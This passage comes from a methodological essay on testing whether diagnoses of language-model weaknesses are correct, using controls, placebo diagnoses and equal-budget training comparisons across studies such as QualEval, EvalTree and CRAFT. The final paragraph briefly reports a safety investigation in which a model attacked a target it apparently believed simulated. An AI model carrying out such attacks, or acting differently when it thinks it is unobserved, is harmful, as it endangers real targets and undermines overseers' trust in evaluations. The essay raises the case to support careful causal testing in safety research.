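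A gain over such a control directly supports the claim about the remedy. It doesn't confirm where the model fails, because a model can also improve on questions where it was already strong. It supports the claim about the cause only if training aimed at other possible causes would have helped less.

### The gains reported for QualEval

Murahari and colleagues offered gains of this kind as evidence that QualEval's diagnoses were faithful. Their diagnosing model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the system worked as follows:

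1. The diagnosing model reads the dataset a few examples at a time, lists the topics and sub-tasks it finds, and repeatedly shortens the lists, to about 15 entries each.
2. It rates how relevant each topic and sub-task is to each example, from 1 to 5.
3. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, assigns two topics and two sub-tasks to every example. It maximises the total relevance while keeping the size of each category within 10% of its estimated share of the data.
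4. The system calculates the target model's score in each category, and the diagnosing model summarises the strengths and weaknesses in words.

Three machine-learning practitioners checked 100 examples and found the topics correct 84% of the time and the sub-tasks 90% of the time.

The training experiment used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as the target model, and the task was to summarise dialogues from the DialogSum dataset. Each training set had the same 250 base examples plus 250 more. In one version, the additional examples came in equal numbers from one to three selected topics. In the control, they came at random from the whole dataset. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary.

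| Selected topics | Score with random examples | Score with selected examples | Difference on these topics | Difference overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 27.6 | 30.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Leisure; outdoor | 26.6; 27.1 | 29.0; 27.7 | 2.4; 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Food ordering; hospitality | 27.8; 28.3 | 31.5; 31.5 | 3.7; 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Leisure; food ordering; hospitality | 26.6; 27.8; 28.3 | 32.0; 32.0; 31.2 | 5.4; 4.2; 2.9 | 4.1 |

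The paper's headline figure, a 15% relative improvement, seems to refer to the 4.1 points in the last row. The comparison has a sensible control and equal budgets, and the selected examples did better every time. So the results are some evidence that the advice was useful, but weak evidence that the diagnosis was faithful.

The gains were not concentrated on the selected topics. In the first two rows, the overall gain was larger than the gain on any selected topic, so dialogues on other topics seem to have improved at least as much. The amount of data doesn't explain the gains well either. The model scored 29.0 on leisure after training on 125 extra leisure dialogues, but 32.0 when only about 83 of the extra dialogues were about leisure and the rest were about food and hospitality.

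It is also unclear whether the selected topics were weak. Murahari and colleagues ask the reader to assume a set of topics on which the model underperforms. If the 15% refers to the 4.1 points, the control model scored about 27 overall, slightly below its scores on food ordering and hospitality. The experiment needed another version with 250 examples from topics that QualEval had not reported as weak, such as job interviews, which were among the most common topics in the data.

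Murahari and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary by chance. They tried five learning rates and kept the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that performed best on validation data. They report scores on DialogSum's validation split and don't mention a separate split for choosing checkpoints. If they used the same examples for both, the reported scores are too high. The control had the same advantage, so this doesn't necessarily favour the selected examples, but choosing the best of several versions makes a small difference harder to trust.

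### EvalTree's training experiment

Zeng and colleagues ran a better-controlled version in 2025. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the MATH benchmark and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. They used EvalTree to list weaknesses from one part of each benchmark, and tested the trained models on the other part (1,000 questions for MATH and 400 for DS-1000).

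For each new training question, they picked a weakness from the list at random and gave GPT-4o mini its description and five example questions. GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and then, separately, its solution. Every training set had 128 questions, and they repeated each experiment with five random seeds. There were three main comparisons:

- **Generic guidance.** The prompt described only the benchmark's general subject, such as mathematical reasoning across algebra, geometry and other fields.
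- **Rival lists of weaknesses.** TextDiff and QualEval supplied lists of the same length as EvalTree's, with nine weaknesses for MATH and five for DS-1000.
- **Real benchmark questions.** The training questions came directly from the part of the benchmark used for the diagnosis.

EvalTree's list gave the highest accuracy on both benchmarks. On MATH, it raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as generic guidance did, which implies that generic guidance added about 1.5 points. The table also includes a version of EvalTree that built its tree with a different clustering method. The figures after ± are standard errors across the seeds.

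| Target model | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Trained with EvalTree's list | 52.4% (±0.3) | 36.9% (±0.3) |
| Trained with the other clustering method's list | 52.9% (±0.7) | 33.4% (±0.4) |

The rival lists are a stronger comparison than the generic guidance. A request for a question on polynomials with complex roots will probably produce something more specialised than a request for a maths question, and specialised questions may be better training data even if the model has no particular weakness there. The rival lists are also specific, so specificity is less likely to explain a win over them. But they also included some real weaknesses, so the win shows that EvalTree's list was more useful as a whole, not that each weakness on it was real. A list of the model's strengths would have been a cleaner control, and EvalTree can produce one by finding nodes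 with unusually high accuracy.

The small standard errors understate the uncertainty. On DS-1000, lists from two versions of the same system led to results 3.5 points apart, about ten times the standard error of either, so a different list from the same method can evidently matter much more than a different seed. Varying the seed also doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 37%, that choice alone gives a standard error of 2.4 points, although comparing models on the same questions reduces its effect on the difference between them. Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on the whole test set, so the results don't show whether the models improved most on the reported weaknesses.

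### Newer studies with equal budgets

*CRAFT*, the system that groups individual grading criteria, makes the same kind of comparison. It trained four small models on 1,000 synthetic examples each, based on CRAFT's weaknesses, EvalTree's weaknesses or prompts drawn at random from the same field. The table gives average scores on seven legal and six financial benchmarks, none of which was used in the diagnosis.

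| Field and model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Legal, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Legal, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

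CRAFT beat random selection in all eight rows, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points in four of them. EvalTree did worse than random selection in three of the eight. The paper measures variation by having each trained model answer the questions several times, which doesn't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. In a separate comparison covering four of these rows, CRAFT's averages differ from those above by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The larger gains look real, but the smaller ones could easily be noise.

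CRAFT also differed from random selection in two ways, because it targeted weaknesses and used written descriptions of skills. Drawing skills at random from CRAFT's own tree would have isolated the effect of targeting.

Several other studies from 2026 favour targeted data. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read chart legends. Training on data aimed at the diagnosed weaknesses worked better than training on the same amount of randomly selected data, including on a separate chart benchmark. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a model for industrial purchasing, compared 25,000 question-and-answer pairs aimed at weaknesses with 25,000 drawn uniformly. The targeted set did slightly better, but the report gives no confidence interval for the difference.

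Varying the degree of targeting gives more information than a single comparison. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) weighted each skill by 1/accuracyᵀ, so a larger T meant more examples of weak skills. Performance rose quickly with T and then levelled off, which suggests that the targeting mattered. However, skills with low accuracy are often hard for every model, and hard examples may be better training data for any model.

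Using another model's weaknesses as a control would help separate these explanations. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, come close to this with agents that operate desktop software. They summarise a small agent's failures on tasks that only a stronger agent completed, then generate new tasks from the summary. Because the stronger agent completed the original tasks, faulty tasks probably don't explain the failures. After training, average success across eight applications rose from 50.7% to 62.2% for one small agent and from 37.7% to 48.7% for another. The data helped most when the summary described the agent being trained, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the size of the gains.

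### A gain that does not single out the reported weakness

An invented example shows why it matters to also try training data aimed at something the diagnosis didn't report. A diagnosing model reports that a target model is weak on slice A and doesn't mention slice B. The developer trains three copies of the target model on equal amounts of data, one on generic data, one on data aimed at A, and one on data aimed at B.

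| Slice | Before training | After generic data | After data aimed at this slice | Added by targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reported) | 50% | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| B (not reported) | 70% | 74% | 84% | 10 points |

A developer who tested only slice A would see accuracy rise by 16 points, compared with 6 for generic data, and might well credit the diagnosis. But targeting helped B just as much:

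(66 − 56) − (84 − 74) = 0

The gain, then, shows that practice on a topic helps with that topic. This was probably true of every slice, so the gain doesn't distinguish A from the others. The remedy still works, and A is still the weaker slice, but the developer already knew A was weaker from the accuracy before training.

The conclusion can depend on the measure. Compared with generic data, targeting removed 10 of every 44 remaining errors in A (23%) and 10 of every 26 in B (38%), so B gained more by this measure. The developer should choose the measure before training. A slice that starts near 100% makes a poor comparison because it has little room to improve.

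The estimate of zero is also uncertain. With 400 held-out questions in each slice, its 95% interval extends about 9 points either way if we treat the four results as independent. Accounting for variation between training runs would widen the interval, while comparing the copies question by question would usually narrow it.

Testing every copy on both slices takes little extra work. If data aimed at B also raised A to 65%, almost all of A's gain would come from something the two targeted sets share, such as harder questions or better solutions.

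### Training sets that test a cause

To test a proposed cause, the developer needs training sets that separate it from other possible causes. In the maths model example, the proposed cause is lost conversions, but most mixed-unit problems are also long, so length could also explain the failures. The developer can make four training sets, one for each combination of length (short or long) and units (single or mixed). The table shows invented results on held-out problems that are long and mix units, on which the model scores 50% before this training.

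| Training problems | Accuracy if lost conversions cause the errors | Accuracy if length causes the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short, one unit | 53% | 53% |
| Short, mixed units | 63% | 53% |
| Long, one unit | 53% | 63% |
| Long, mixed units | 63% | 63% |

A developer who only followed the diagnosis would mostly get problems like those in the last set, which gives the same result under both explanations. The short mixed-unit problems and the long one-unit problems help distinguish the explanations. If both sets improve performance, the errors may have two causes, or both sets may teach the same skill.

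The sets should contain the same number of problems and the same amount of text, since otherwise the long problems provide more training. *IndustryLLM* included a comparison matched on the amount of text for a similar reason. The same model should write all the solutions. For each set, the developer should repeat both the generation and the training several times.

Even a clear improvement is only indirect evidence for the proposed cause, because training can give the model a skill that makes up for a fault elsewhere. If practice at writing out conversions helps, the original errors may still have come from crude comparisons of numbers and units, like those that Sasaki and colleagues found. Editing the units and rerunning the original model tests directly whether mixed units cause the errors. This takes much less compute than training, so it makes sense to do it first and to train only if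 the test doesn't rule out the proposed cause.

### Keeping the held-out data unseen

Splitting a benchmark at random doesn't guarantee that the test questions are new. The two parts may contain near-copies of the same problem, and the model that writes the training data may have memorized parts of the benchmark. For example, GPT-4o mini could have been trained on MATH questions, and a specific request might make it more likely to reproduce them than a general one would. Developers should therefore search the generated training data for close matches to the test questions.

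*CRAFT* reduced this risk by testing on separate benchmarks, but these used formats such as multiple choice, classification and numerical answers, whereas the diagnosis came from long written answers. A better score at classifying financial sentiment is weak evidence that the model had struggled with the reported skill. The best test set has new questions from the reported slice. Separate benchmarks can then show whether the improvement carries over.

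Held-out data also become a less reliable test the more often they are reused. Suppose a team tries ten useless fixes on 1,000 test questions. Each fix randomly changes 100 answers, and each change is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The measured gain from each fix then has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the best of the ten will on average appear to gain about 1.5 points. Generic guidance produced a gain of about that size in Zeng and colleagues' experiment on MATH.

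The usual solution is to divide the data into three parts. The developer gives the first part to the diagnosing model, uses the second to choose among fixes and checkpoints, and uses the third only once, to measure the final result. Alibaba's team used its own industrial benchmark throughout development, so it calls its score on that benchmark a "development diagnostic".

### Harm outside the slice

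A fix can improve the model's performance on the reported slice and make it worse overall. If the slice contains a tenth of the questions, a loss of 1.2 points on the rest, which is easy to miss, outweighs a gain of 10 points on the slice.

He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, measure both effects before collecting new data. They retrain the model M with extra weight on examples from a weak group c, which gives a new model M′, and calculate

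generalisation = accuracy of M′ on unseen examples from c − accuracy of M on them

interference = accuracy of M on all validation data − accuracy of M′ on it

A group is worth fixing if generalisation is high and interference is low. One of He and colleagues' methods for finding weak groups sorted film reviews into groups in which every review had the same correct answer, positive or negative. Retraining raised accuracy within a group by 13 points on average but lowered accuracy on all reviews by 19, so a developer who checked only the weak group would have counted it as a success. He and colleagues think this happened because the model could do better on a group just by giving that group's answer more often.

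A higher average can also obscure lower scores on some benchmarks. In *CRAFT*, Qwen3-8B's average on the financial benchmarks was 1 point higher with CRAFT's data than with random data. Its score for classifying sentiment was 10 points higher, but its scores on two benchmarks of questions about financial documents were 9 and 12 points lower.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) gives one reason for such harm. A description of a failure identifies the wrong behaviour but not the cases where the correction shouldn't apply. If every maths problem added to the training data needs a unit conversion, the model may start converting units in problems that don't need it. Both the training data and the test should therefore include similar problems that need no conversion.

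### When the diagnosis is right but the fix fails

A failed fix is not strong evidence against a diagnosis either, because the same diagnosis can lead to both good and bad fixes. He et al. tried two fixes for the ten weakest groups in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. When people labelled new examples written by GPT-3, average accuracy on these groups rose from 60.6% to 64.9%. When a program paraphrased the existing examples instead, average accuracy on the groups fell to 53.3%, and accuracy on the whole test set fell from 93.5% to 86.5%.

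More data may also be the wrong fix. In a task of detecting duplicate questions, He and colleagues found groups with many errors, but adding data brought no clear benefit. The existing labels were inconsistent. For example, "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. More examples with labels like these wouldn't teach the model a consistent rule, so He and colleagues suggest cleaning the data instead.

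Sometimes the target model can't use good advice. *Skill Transfer* (2026) studied written instructions, called skills, that developers had prepared for strong agents. In six of eight tests, weaker agents did worse with the instructions than with none. For example, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on spreadsheet tasks fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The paper attributes this to missing steps that the strong agent takes without being told. Revising the instructions after comparing the runs of weak and strong agents raised success by 4.7 to 23 points over the original instructions, and by up to 12 points over revisions based only on the weak agent's failures.

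If a fix fails, a developer should check whether it changed the intended behaviour before rejecting the diagnosis. If the maths model still skips conversions after training, the training failed and the diagnosis remains untested. If the model writes out every conversion correctly but makes as many errors as before, skipped conversions were probably not the main cause.

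## Fixes that work although the diagnosis is wrong

A successful fix can be as misleading about a diagnosis as a failed one. Suppose a developer asks a language model to use the mixed-units diagnosis to write a better prompt for the maths model. The language model writes ten prompts, and the developer keeps the one that scores best on validation questions. Accuracy on held-out mixed-unit problems rises from 58% to 68%. The chosen prompt includes an instruction to put all quantities into one unit, but it also includes instructions to reread the problem, write out each step and put the answer on the last line.

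Rereading may have helped with long problems, which were the real difficulty. The last-line rule may have let the parser find correct answers it used to miss, and writing out steps is general advice that helps with many maths problems. Selection could also explain the gain, because prompts vary in quality by chance and the best of ten is usually better than a typical one.

Fixes for agents often combine advice with extra attempts, which make at least one success more likely whatever the advice is. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models reflected on their failures and tried again. Pass rates rose for every model, yet the same category of failure recurred in 85% of the new attempts. Some of the reflection prompts did no better than a plain instruction to retry.

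### Giving a tutor the wrong diagnosis

A placebo diagnosis can show how much of a gain depends on the diagnosis's content. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on maths tutoring in *MisconceptDialogue*. GPT-5-mini played students with known misconceptions, and five small open models tutored them. A session counted as a success if the student then solved a new problem. Without tutoring, the students solved 6.6% of these problems.

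Sessions succeeded 76.6% of the time when the tutors knew the student's actual misconception, 80.8% when the researchers told them a different misconception of the same broad type, and 78.5% when they had no diagnosis at all. These differences could be due to chance. A developer who had tested only the correct diagnosis would have seen success rise from 7% to 77%, and could easily have credited the diagnosis for the increase.

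Each figure comes from 530 sessions, enough to detect a 7-point difference 80% of the time but a 5-point difference only 56% of the time. The result could also have arisen because the tutors ignored the diagnosis, because the simulated students would have recovered under any competent tutoring, or because the model that judged the answers missed real differences. If the tutors ignored the diagnosis, a better tutor might still benefit from a correct diagnosis. A placebo test should therefore include a check that the real diagnosis and the placebo lead to different fixes.

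### Rewriting a prompt from wrong answers

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, asked whether error feedback has to be correct to improve a prompt. A popular family of methods treats written feedback like a gradient, the quantity that tells a training algorithm how to change a network's parameters to reduce its errors. One round works as follows:

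1. The target model answers a few training questions using the current prompt.
2. A template puts its answers next to the correct ones.
3. A language model explains how the answers should change.
4. It then explains how the prompt should change to produce better answers.
5. It rewrites the prompt accordingly, and the next round begins.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a diagnosis. If the gradient comparison were accurate, wrong answers in step 2 should push the prompt in the wrong direction and lower the target model's accuracy on new questions.

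The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout and started from plain prompts such as "Answer the given multiple choice question." They ran ten rounds of three questions each on three datasets: expert-level science questions (GPQA), puzzles about who is telling the truth (Web of Lies), and calculations with newly invented operators (Multistep Arithmetic). The template contained the correct answers in one condition, wrong answers in a second, and no reference answers in a third. A wrong answer was, for example, the next option on a GPQA question or a number up to 10 away from the right one in arithmetic.

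They also varied how the system used feedback and how it adopted new prompts. The feedback either went through the separate steps above or led directly to a new prompt. In one version, the system adopted every new prompt, with 30 trials per condition. In the other, it wrote three candidates each round and adopted the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions, with 5 trials per condition. With three datasets, this made 12 comparisons between correct and wrong answers.

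None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant loss from wrong answers, and the smallest p-value was about 0.2. If wrong answers had lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, a comparison with 30 trials would have detected it 79% of the time, but one with 5 trials only 12%. Large losses are therefore unlikely in the 30-trial comparisons, where the system adopted every prompt. The 5-trial comparisons, which used validation, provide little evidence by themselves. Smaller losses remain possible in both.

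The general pattern had two exceptions. On Web of Lies, leaving out the answers significantly lowered accuracy in both 30-trial comparisons, but using wrong answers did not. This may be because Claude answered "unknown" too often on these puzzles, and that response would usually be marked wrong even against a made-up answer. Wrong answers in the validation set also lowered accuracy in one of six exploratory comparisons, on Multistep Arithmetic. This is plausible because choosing the best candidate requires correct scores, but one such result in six could also be chance.

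Melcer and colleagues think the rewriting mostly improves the model's general approach to the task. The new prompts contain instructions to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to be brief enough to stay under the length limit, but rarely a lesson from a particular question. Two other results support this explanation. Asking a model to improve the prompt, with no training questions, raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. After 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, paired with consistently wrong answers, the target model had not learned to give those answers.

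On Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, rewriting based on feedback beat asking for a general improvement, so the failures did contribute something. But the study used one model from early 2025, and its results varied a lot between trials, so it is better evidence that a gain can occur without correct feedback than that correct feedback never helps.

### A false explanation that made a better prompt

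One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a plainly false explanation. In that run, a second model acted as a critic in place of the answer key. The target model had answered "unknown" throughout a batch, and the critic said that all three characters in one puzzle were telling the truth, although the puzzle didn't establish whether one of them was. The feedback then generalised this mistake, and the new prompt included the claim that these puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

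Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, and only the one with this claim affected accuracy. It worked because "unknown" is rarely the right answer in this dataset, and the model gave it far too often. Feedback based on the true answers had to allow for the exceptions, so it usually led to softer advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". That advice was more accurate but less effective, because the model often followed it only partly and still gave up early.

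Selection also helped. A follow-up on the same puzzles varied the number of candidate prompts per round. Validating one candidate per round did not clearly beat adopting every prompt, but validating five did. The benefit seems to have come mainly from more chances to find a good prompt rather than from rejecting bad ones.

### Feedback on failed programs

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the parts of a common kind of feedback, in which a model is given its failed program and the tests it failed. The study used three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) and 290 pairings of a model with a programming problem on which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition allowed four new attempts, and a problem counted as solved if one of them passed both the public tests and a hidden set. A placebo condition replaced the facts about failed tests with the same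 number of generic statements about requirements.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and the placebo | 11 |
| Facts about the failed tests | 15 |
| A notice of failure and a request for a different solution | 23 |
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and facts about the failed tests | 26 |

The models solved more problems with the real facts than with the placebo. Of the problems solved in only one of these two conditions, 22 were solved with the facts and 7 with the placebo. Yet models given the facts and the failed program solved no more problems than they did in fresh attempts with no feedback. Seeing the failed program apparently hurt these models' performance, and the facts made up for it. A developer would have needed both comparisons to see that the content of the feedback mattered but that giving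 it was no better than starting again.

Even the advantage over the placebo is uncertain. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the placebo alone solved three and the facts alone solved one, although such small numbers show little. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reports a further test on 40 difficult cases, in which the model solved 10 with prompts containing real error patterns and 12 with placebo prompts. The study also tested small add-ons to the model. The model solved 8 cases with an add-on trained on real error content, 8 with no add-on, and 10 with an add-on trained on errors assigned to the wrong tasks. These counts cover only the public tests and are too small to establish that real and placebo feedback work equally well.

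### Shuffled feedback on software tests

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote tests intended to expose faulty programs. Over three rounds, they received feedback on which faulty programs each earlier test had caught. A placebo condition kept the feedback's format, history length and total catches, but shuffled which test had caught which program. In a third condition, the models received no feedback and made independent attempts with the same number of candidate tests. The table shows differences in the percentage of other faulty programs caught.

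| Model and tasks | Real feedback minus none | Placebo minus none | Real minus placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 114 tasks | −6.1 | −6.2 | 0.1 (−1.6 to 1.8) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 114 tasks | 2.7 | 3.2 | −0.5 (−2.1 to 1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 138 new tasks | −9.4 | −11.4 | 2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 138 new tasks | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 (−1.4 to 2.0) |

Qwen3.5 improved and Qwen2.5 got worse with feedback about caught programs, but the placebo had nearly the same effects. Most of the change therefore came from the multi-round format or a rough indication of performance, rather than the information about caught programs.

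On the new tasks, real feedback may have helped Qwen2.5 a little. Part of that advantage arose because the model produced slightly more usable tests with real feedback. When Liang and colleagues kept equal numbers of usable tests from both conditions, the difference fell from 2.0 points to −0.3. They had decided in advance to call the conditions equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero, and real feedback superior only if it lay entirely above 2 points. Neither model's results met either standard, so it remains unclear whether the specific feedback helps.

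In the same study, a scoring fault inflated a gain. Adding altered copies of existing tests seemed to catch about 12% more of the faulty programs on the 114 tasks. But the scoring took the correct outputs from a single accepted program, and many of the new tests were invalid inputs, on which programs can reasonably differ. Checking the tests against other accepted programs reduced the gain to about 2 points. With the same number of candidates, writing independent new tests did 6 to 11 points better than altering existing ones.

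### Random edits in place of advice

A random fix can also serve as the placebo for a diagnosis. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 sets of laboratory data on how mutations affect proteins. A prediction program started with 96 measurements and received 96 more, about one laboratory plate, in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5 read a report on the program's errors, then changed the program's settings and its rule for choosing the next measurements. The control made random changes of similar size. Both kept a change to the prediction method only if it improved the score on measurements already received.

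The main measure was how well the program ranked unseen variants. The correlation averaged about 0.53 with both Claude's edits and random ones, but the interval was too wide to show that the two were equivalent. Claude's edits did better at identifying the best variants, scoring 0.391 against 0.359. In exploratory comparisons that fixed the choice of measurements in advance, Claude's edits also clearly beat making no edits, but the measures on which they did so depended on how the measurements were chosen.

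It is less clear whether the diagnostic report contributed to these gains. Replacing the report with a single score barely changed the ranking results, and one round of advice did about as well as repeated advice. Claude may have improved the program by drawing on general knowledge of which settings tend to work for such programs, rather than by diagnosing this one.

### A bare notice of failure

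Agents usually keep a record of each failed action and its error message so that they can avoid repeating it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record had the opposite effect on six very small models, with 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In simulated office tasks, the failed action was never the model's most likely output before the failure. After the failure was recorded, it was the most likely output in 19% of cases on average.

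Gumaan then replaced the failed call with a short diagnosis, for instance that an argument had the wrong format. For two models, this lowered the natural logarithm of the probability of repeating the call by 16.4 on average. A bare notice that the attempt had failed lowered it by 18.6. The improvement came from removing the text of the failed call, and the diagnosis added nothing. Gumaan did not measure whether the new call was correct, and an agent may still need the diagnosis for that.

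Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks under different conditions.

| Change | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Software that blocks failed calls | 42% | 8% |
| Failed attempt deleted from the record | 33% | 80% |

The agent solved four more tasks with the instruction added. A developer who believed that the agent failed because it repeated itself would have taken this as confirmation. But the fall in repetition was within the range of chance, and in the earlier measurements the instruction had hardly changed the probability of a repeat. Directly blocking repeats removed most of them but did not help the agent solve any more tasks. The instruction seems to have helped in some other way, which Gumaan does not explain.

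Deleting the failed attempt made repetition much worse because the model always produced its most likely output, so the same context led to the same call. İşcan's code models sampled with some randomness, so their fresh attempts could differ.

### Where the content made a difference

In other work, real content has outperformed placebos. In *SRPO* (2026), models learn from written reflections on their attempts. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems was 73.3% with reflections on the right problem, 66.5% with reflections on unrelated problems, and 65.8% with none. Shuffling the words or sentences also removed most of the benefit. The placebo reflections matched the real ones in length, so extra text cannot explain the difference.

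*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts improved more after feedback on failures than after feedback on correct answers. In one example, a prompt's accuracy went from 74.1% to 88.9% after feedback on a failed case, but to 38.5% after feedback on a solved one. So failures contain useful information, but the experiment did not compare right and wrong explanations of the same failure. Repeated fixes for hard cases also made a prompt longer and more specialised, and after 12 steps its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

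The benefit varies by task. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), revising prompts from failures alone raised accuracy on one maths benchmark from 34.0% to 67.7%, but lowered accuracy on GPQA by 3.1 points. On an instruction-following test, the best strategy was to show the model no examples and use validation to choose among prompts. The highest GPQA score, 66.4%, came from a strategy that kept the original prompt. That prompt scored 65.3% in a separate evaluation, so a one-point gain can come from rerunning the same test.

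Feedback rarely explains every corrected answer, even when it helps. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) sorted corrections by apparent cause, such as feedback, the model's own reflection or a second look at the question's requirements. In one comparison, feedback accounted for 58.7% of corrections when a model wrote it and 41.1% when it came from another source.

### Four versions of the same fix

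These studies suggest a test for any diagnosis that leads to a fix. The same model writes the fix four times, once each with no diagnosis, a placebo diagnosis, a plausible rival diagnosis and the real diagnosis. In the maths example, the rival would blame long problem statements. The three diagnoses should have the same length and format. All four versions should get the same number of candidates and attempts, and the same validation questions.

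The table gives invented results on held-out mixed-unit problems. In all three cases, accuracy rose from 58% to 68% after the fix based on the real diagnosis, so a developer who tested only that fix could not tell the cases apart.

| What the fixing model received | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Placebo diagnosis | 68% | 60% | 60% |
| Rival diagnosis (length) | 68% | 68% | 60% |
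| Real diagnosis (mixed units) | 68% | 68% | 68% |

In case 1, the search for a better prompt produced the whole gain, and the developer could have skipped the diagnosis. In case 2, sensible advice about these problems was enough, whichever cause it named. Naming mixed units as the cause mattered only in case 3. If the placebo had worked better than giving no diagnosis, its extra text or generic advice would have been responsible.

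A diagnosis of a different model is an easy placebo to obtain, but it may be partly true of the target model if the two share weaknesses. A developer can also shuffle which of the target model's answers are marked as failures, then have the diagnosing model explain the supposed failures. The resulting diagnosis will have the usual style and the right subject but describe a pattern that doesn't exist. Using several placebos is better than using one, because any single placebo may happen to contain good or harmful advice.

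A placebo that does harm can make a useless diagnosis look good by comparison. İşcan therefore requires real feedback to beat no feedback first, and then the placebo. The hardest comparison is with a rival diagnosis. EvalTree's training experiment made a similar comparison, using other systems' lists of weaknesses.

### How many runs it takes

Each run has to repeat the whole procedure, from writing the fix to testing it. Testing one prompt on thousands of questions measures that prompt precisely, but it doesn't show what another prompt written from the same diagnosis would have achieved. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per version needed to detect a true difference of δ about 80% of the time is roughly

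n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

If the standard deviation is 3 points, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 16 runs of each version, a difference of 2 points takes 36, and a difference of 1 point takes 144. Comparing more than one pair of versions requires a stricter threshold and somewhat more runs.

To show that the real diagnosis and the placebo work equally well, the developer needs to choose in advance a margin within which their results count as equal, as Liang and colleagues did. With the same standard deviation and a margin of 2 points, this takes about 47 runs of each version if the true difference is zero. If that is too many runs, it is better to start with the comparison with no diagnosis, which shows whether the diagnosis has added anything.

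### When the gain is enough

A developer often doesn't need a correct diagnosis if the fix will be used only on the kind of task it was tested on. The false claim about definite answers worked better as a prompt for Web of Lies than the truth did, so someone who only wanted a higher score on those puzzles had no reason to reject it. The developer still needs to test the fix on fresh held-out questions and check whether it does harm elsewhere.

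The explanation matters once the developer uses it to decide where else the fix will work. Suppose a model solves 70% of the puzzles that have an answer, says "unknown" to the rest, and recognises 90% of the puzzles that have no answer. Forbidding "unknown" raises the share of answerable puzzles it solves to 90%, but it then gets every unanswerable puzzle wrong. If 5% of puzzles have no answer, overall accuracy rises from 71% to 85.5%. If half have no answer, it falls from 80% to 45%. A developer who believed that such puzzles always have answers would not expect this fall, but one who knew that the model gave up too easily would. The fix can also do harm when a newer model replaces the old one. If the new model no longer gives up too easily, the rule doesn't help it solve more puzzles and still makes it get the unanswerable ones wrong.

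A false diagnosis can also end an investigation too early. If the prompt based on mixed units raises accuracy to 68%, the team may think it understands the weakness and never examine the effect of problem length, although fixing the long problems could raise accuracy much more. And if a placebo prompt would have worked as well, the team could skip the diagnoses and simply try more candidate prompts.

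A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when readers rely on the explanation itself, as in a safety report. In the AI Security Institute's investigation of Mythos 5, correcting the model's apparent belief that its target was simulated did not stop the attacks, but adding instructions not to attack mostly did. If the researchers had made both changes at once, attacks would have fallen sharply, and the result would have seemed to confirm that the model attacked because it mistook the target for a simulation. Readers might then have trusted the model in situations where the target is clearly real and the model has no instructions not to attack. A developer who has tested only the combined fix can report that it reduced the attacks, but should describe the reason as unknown.
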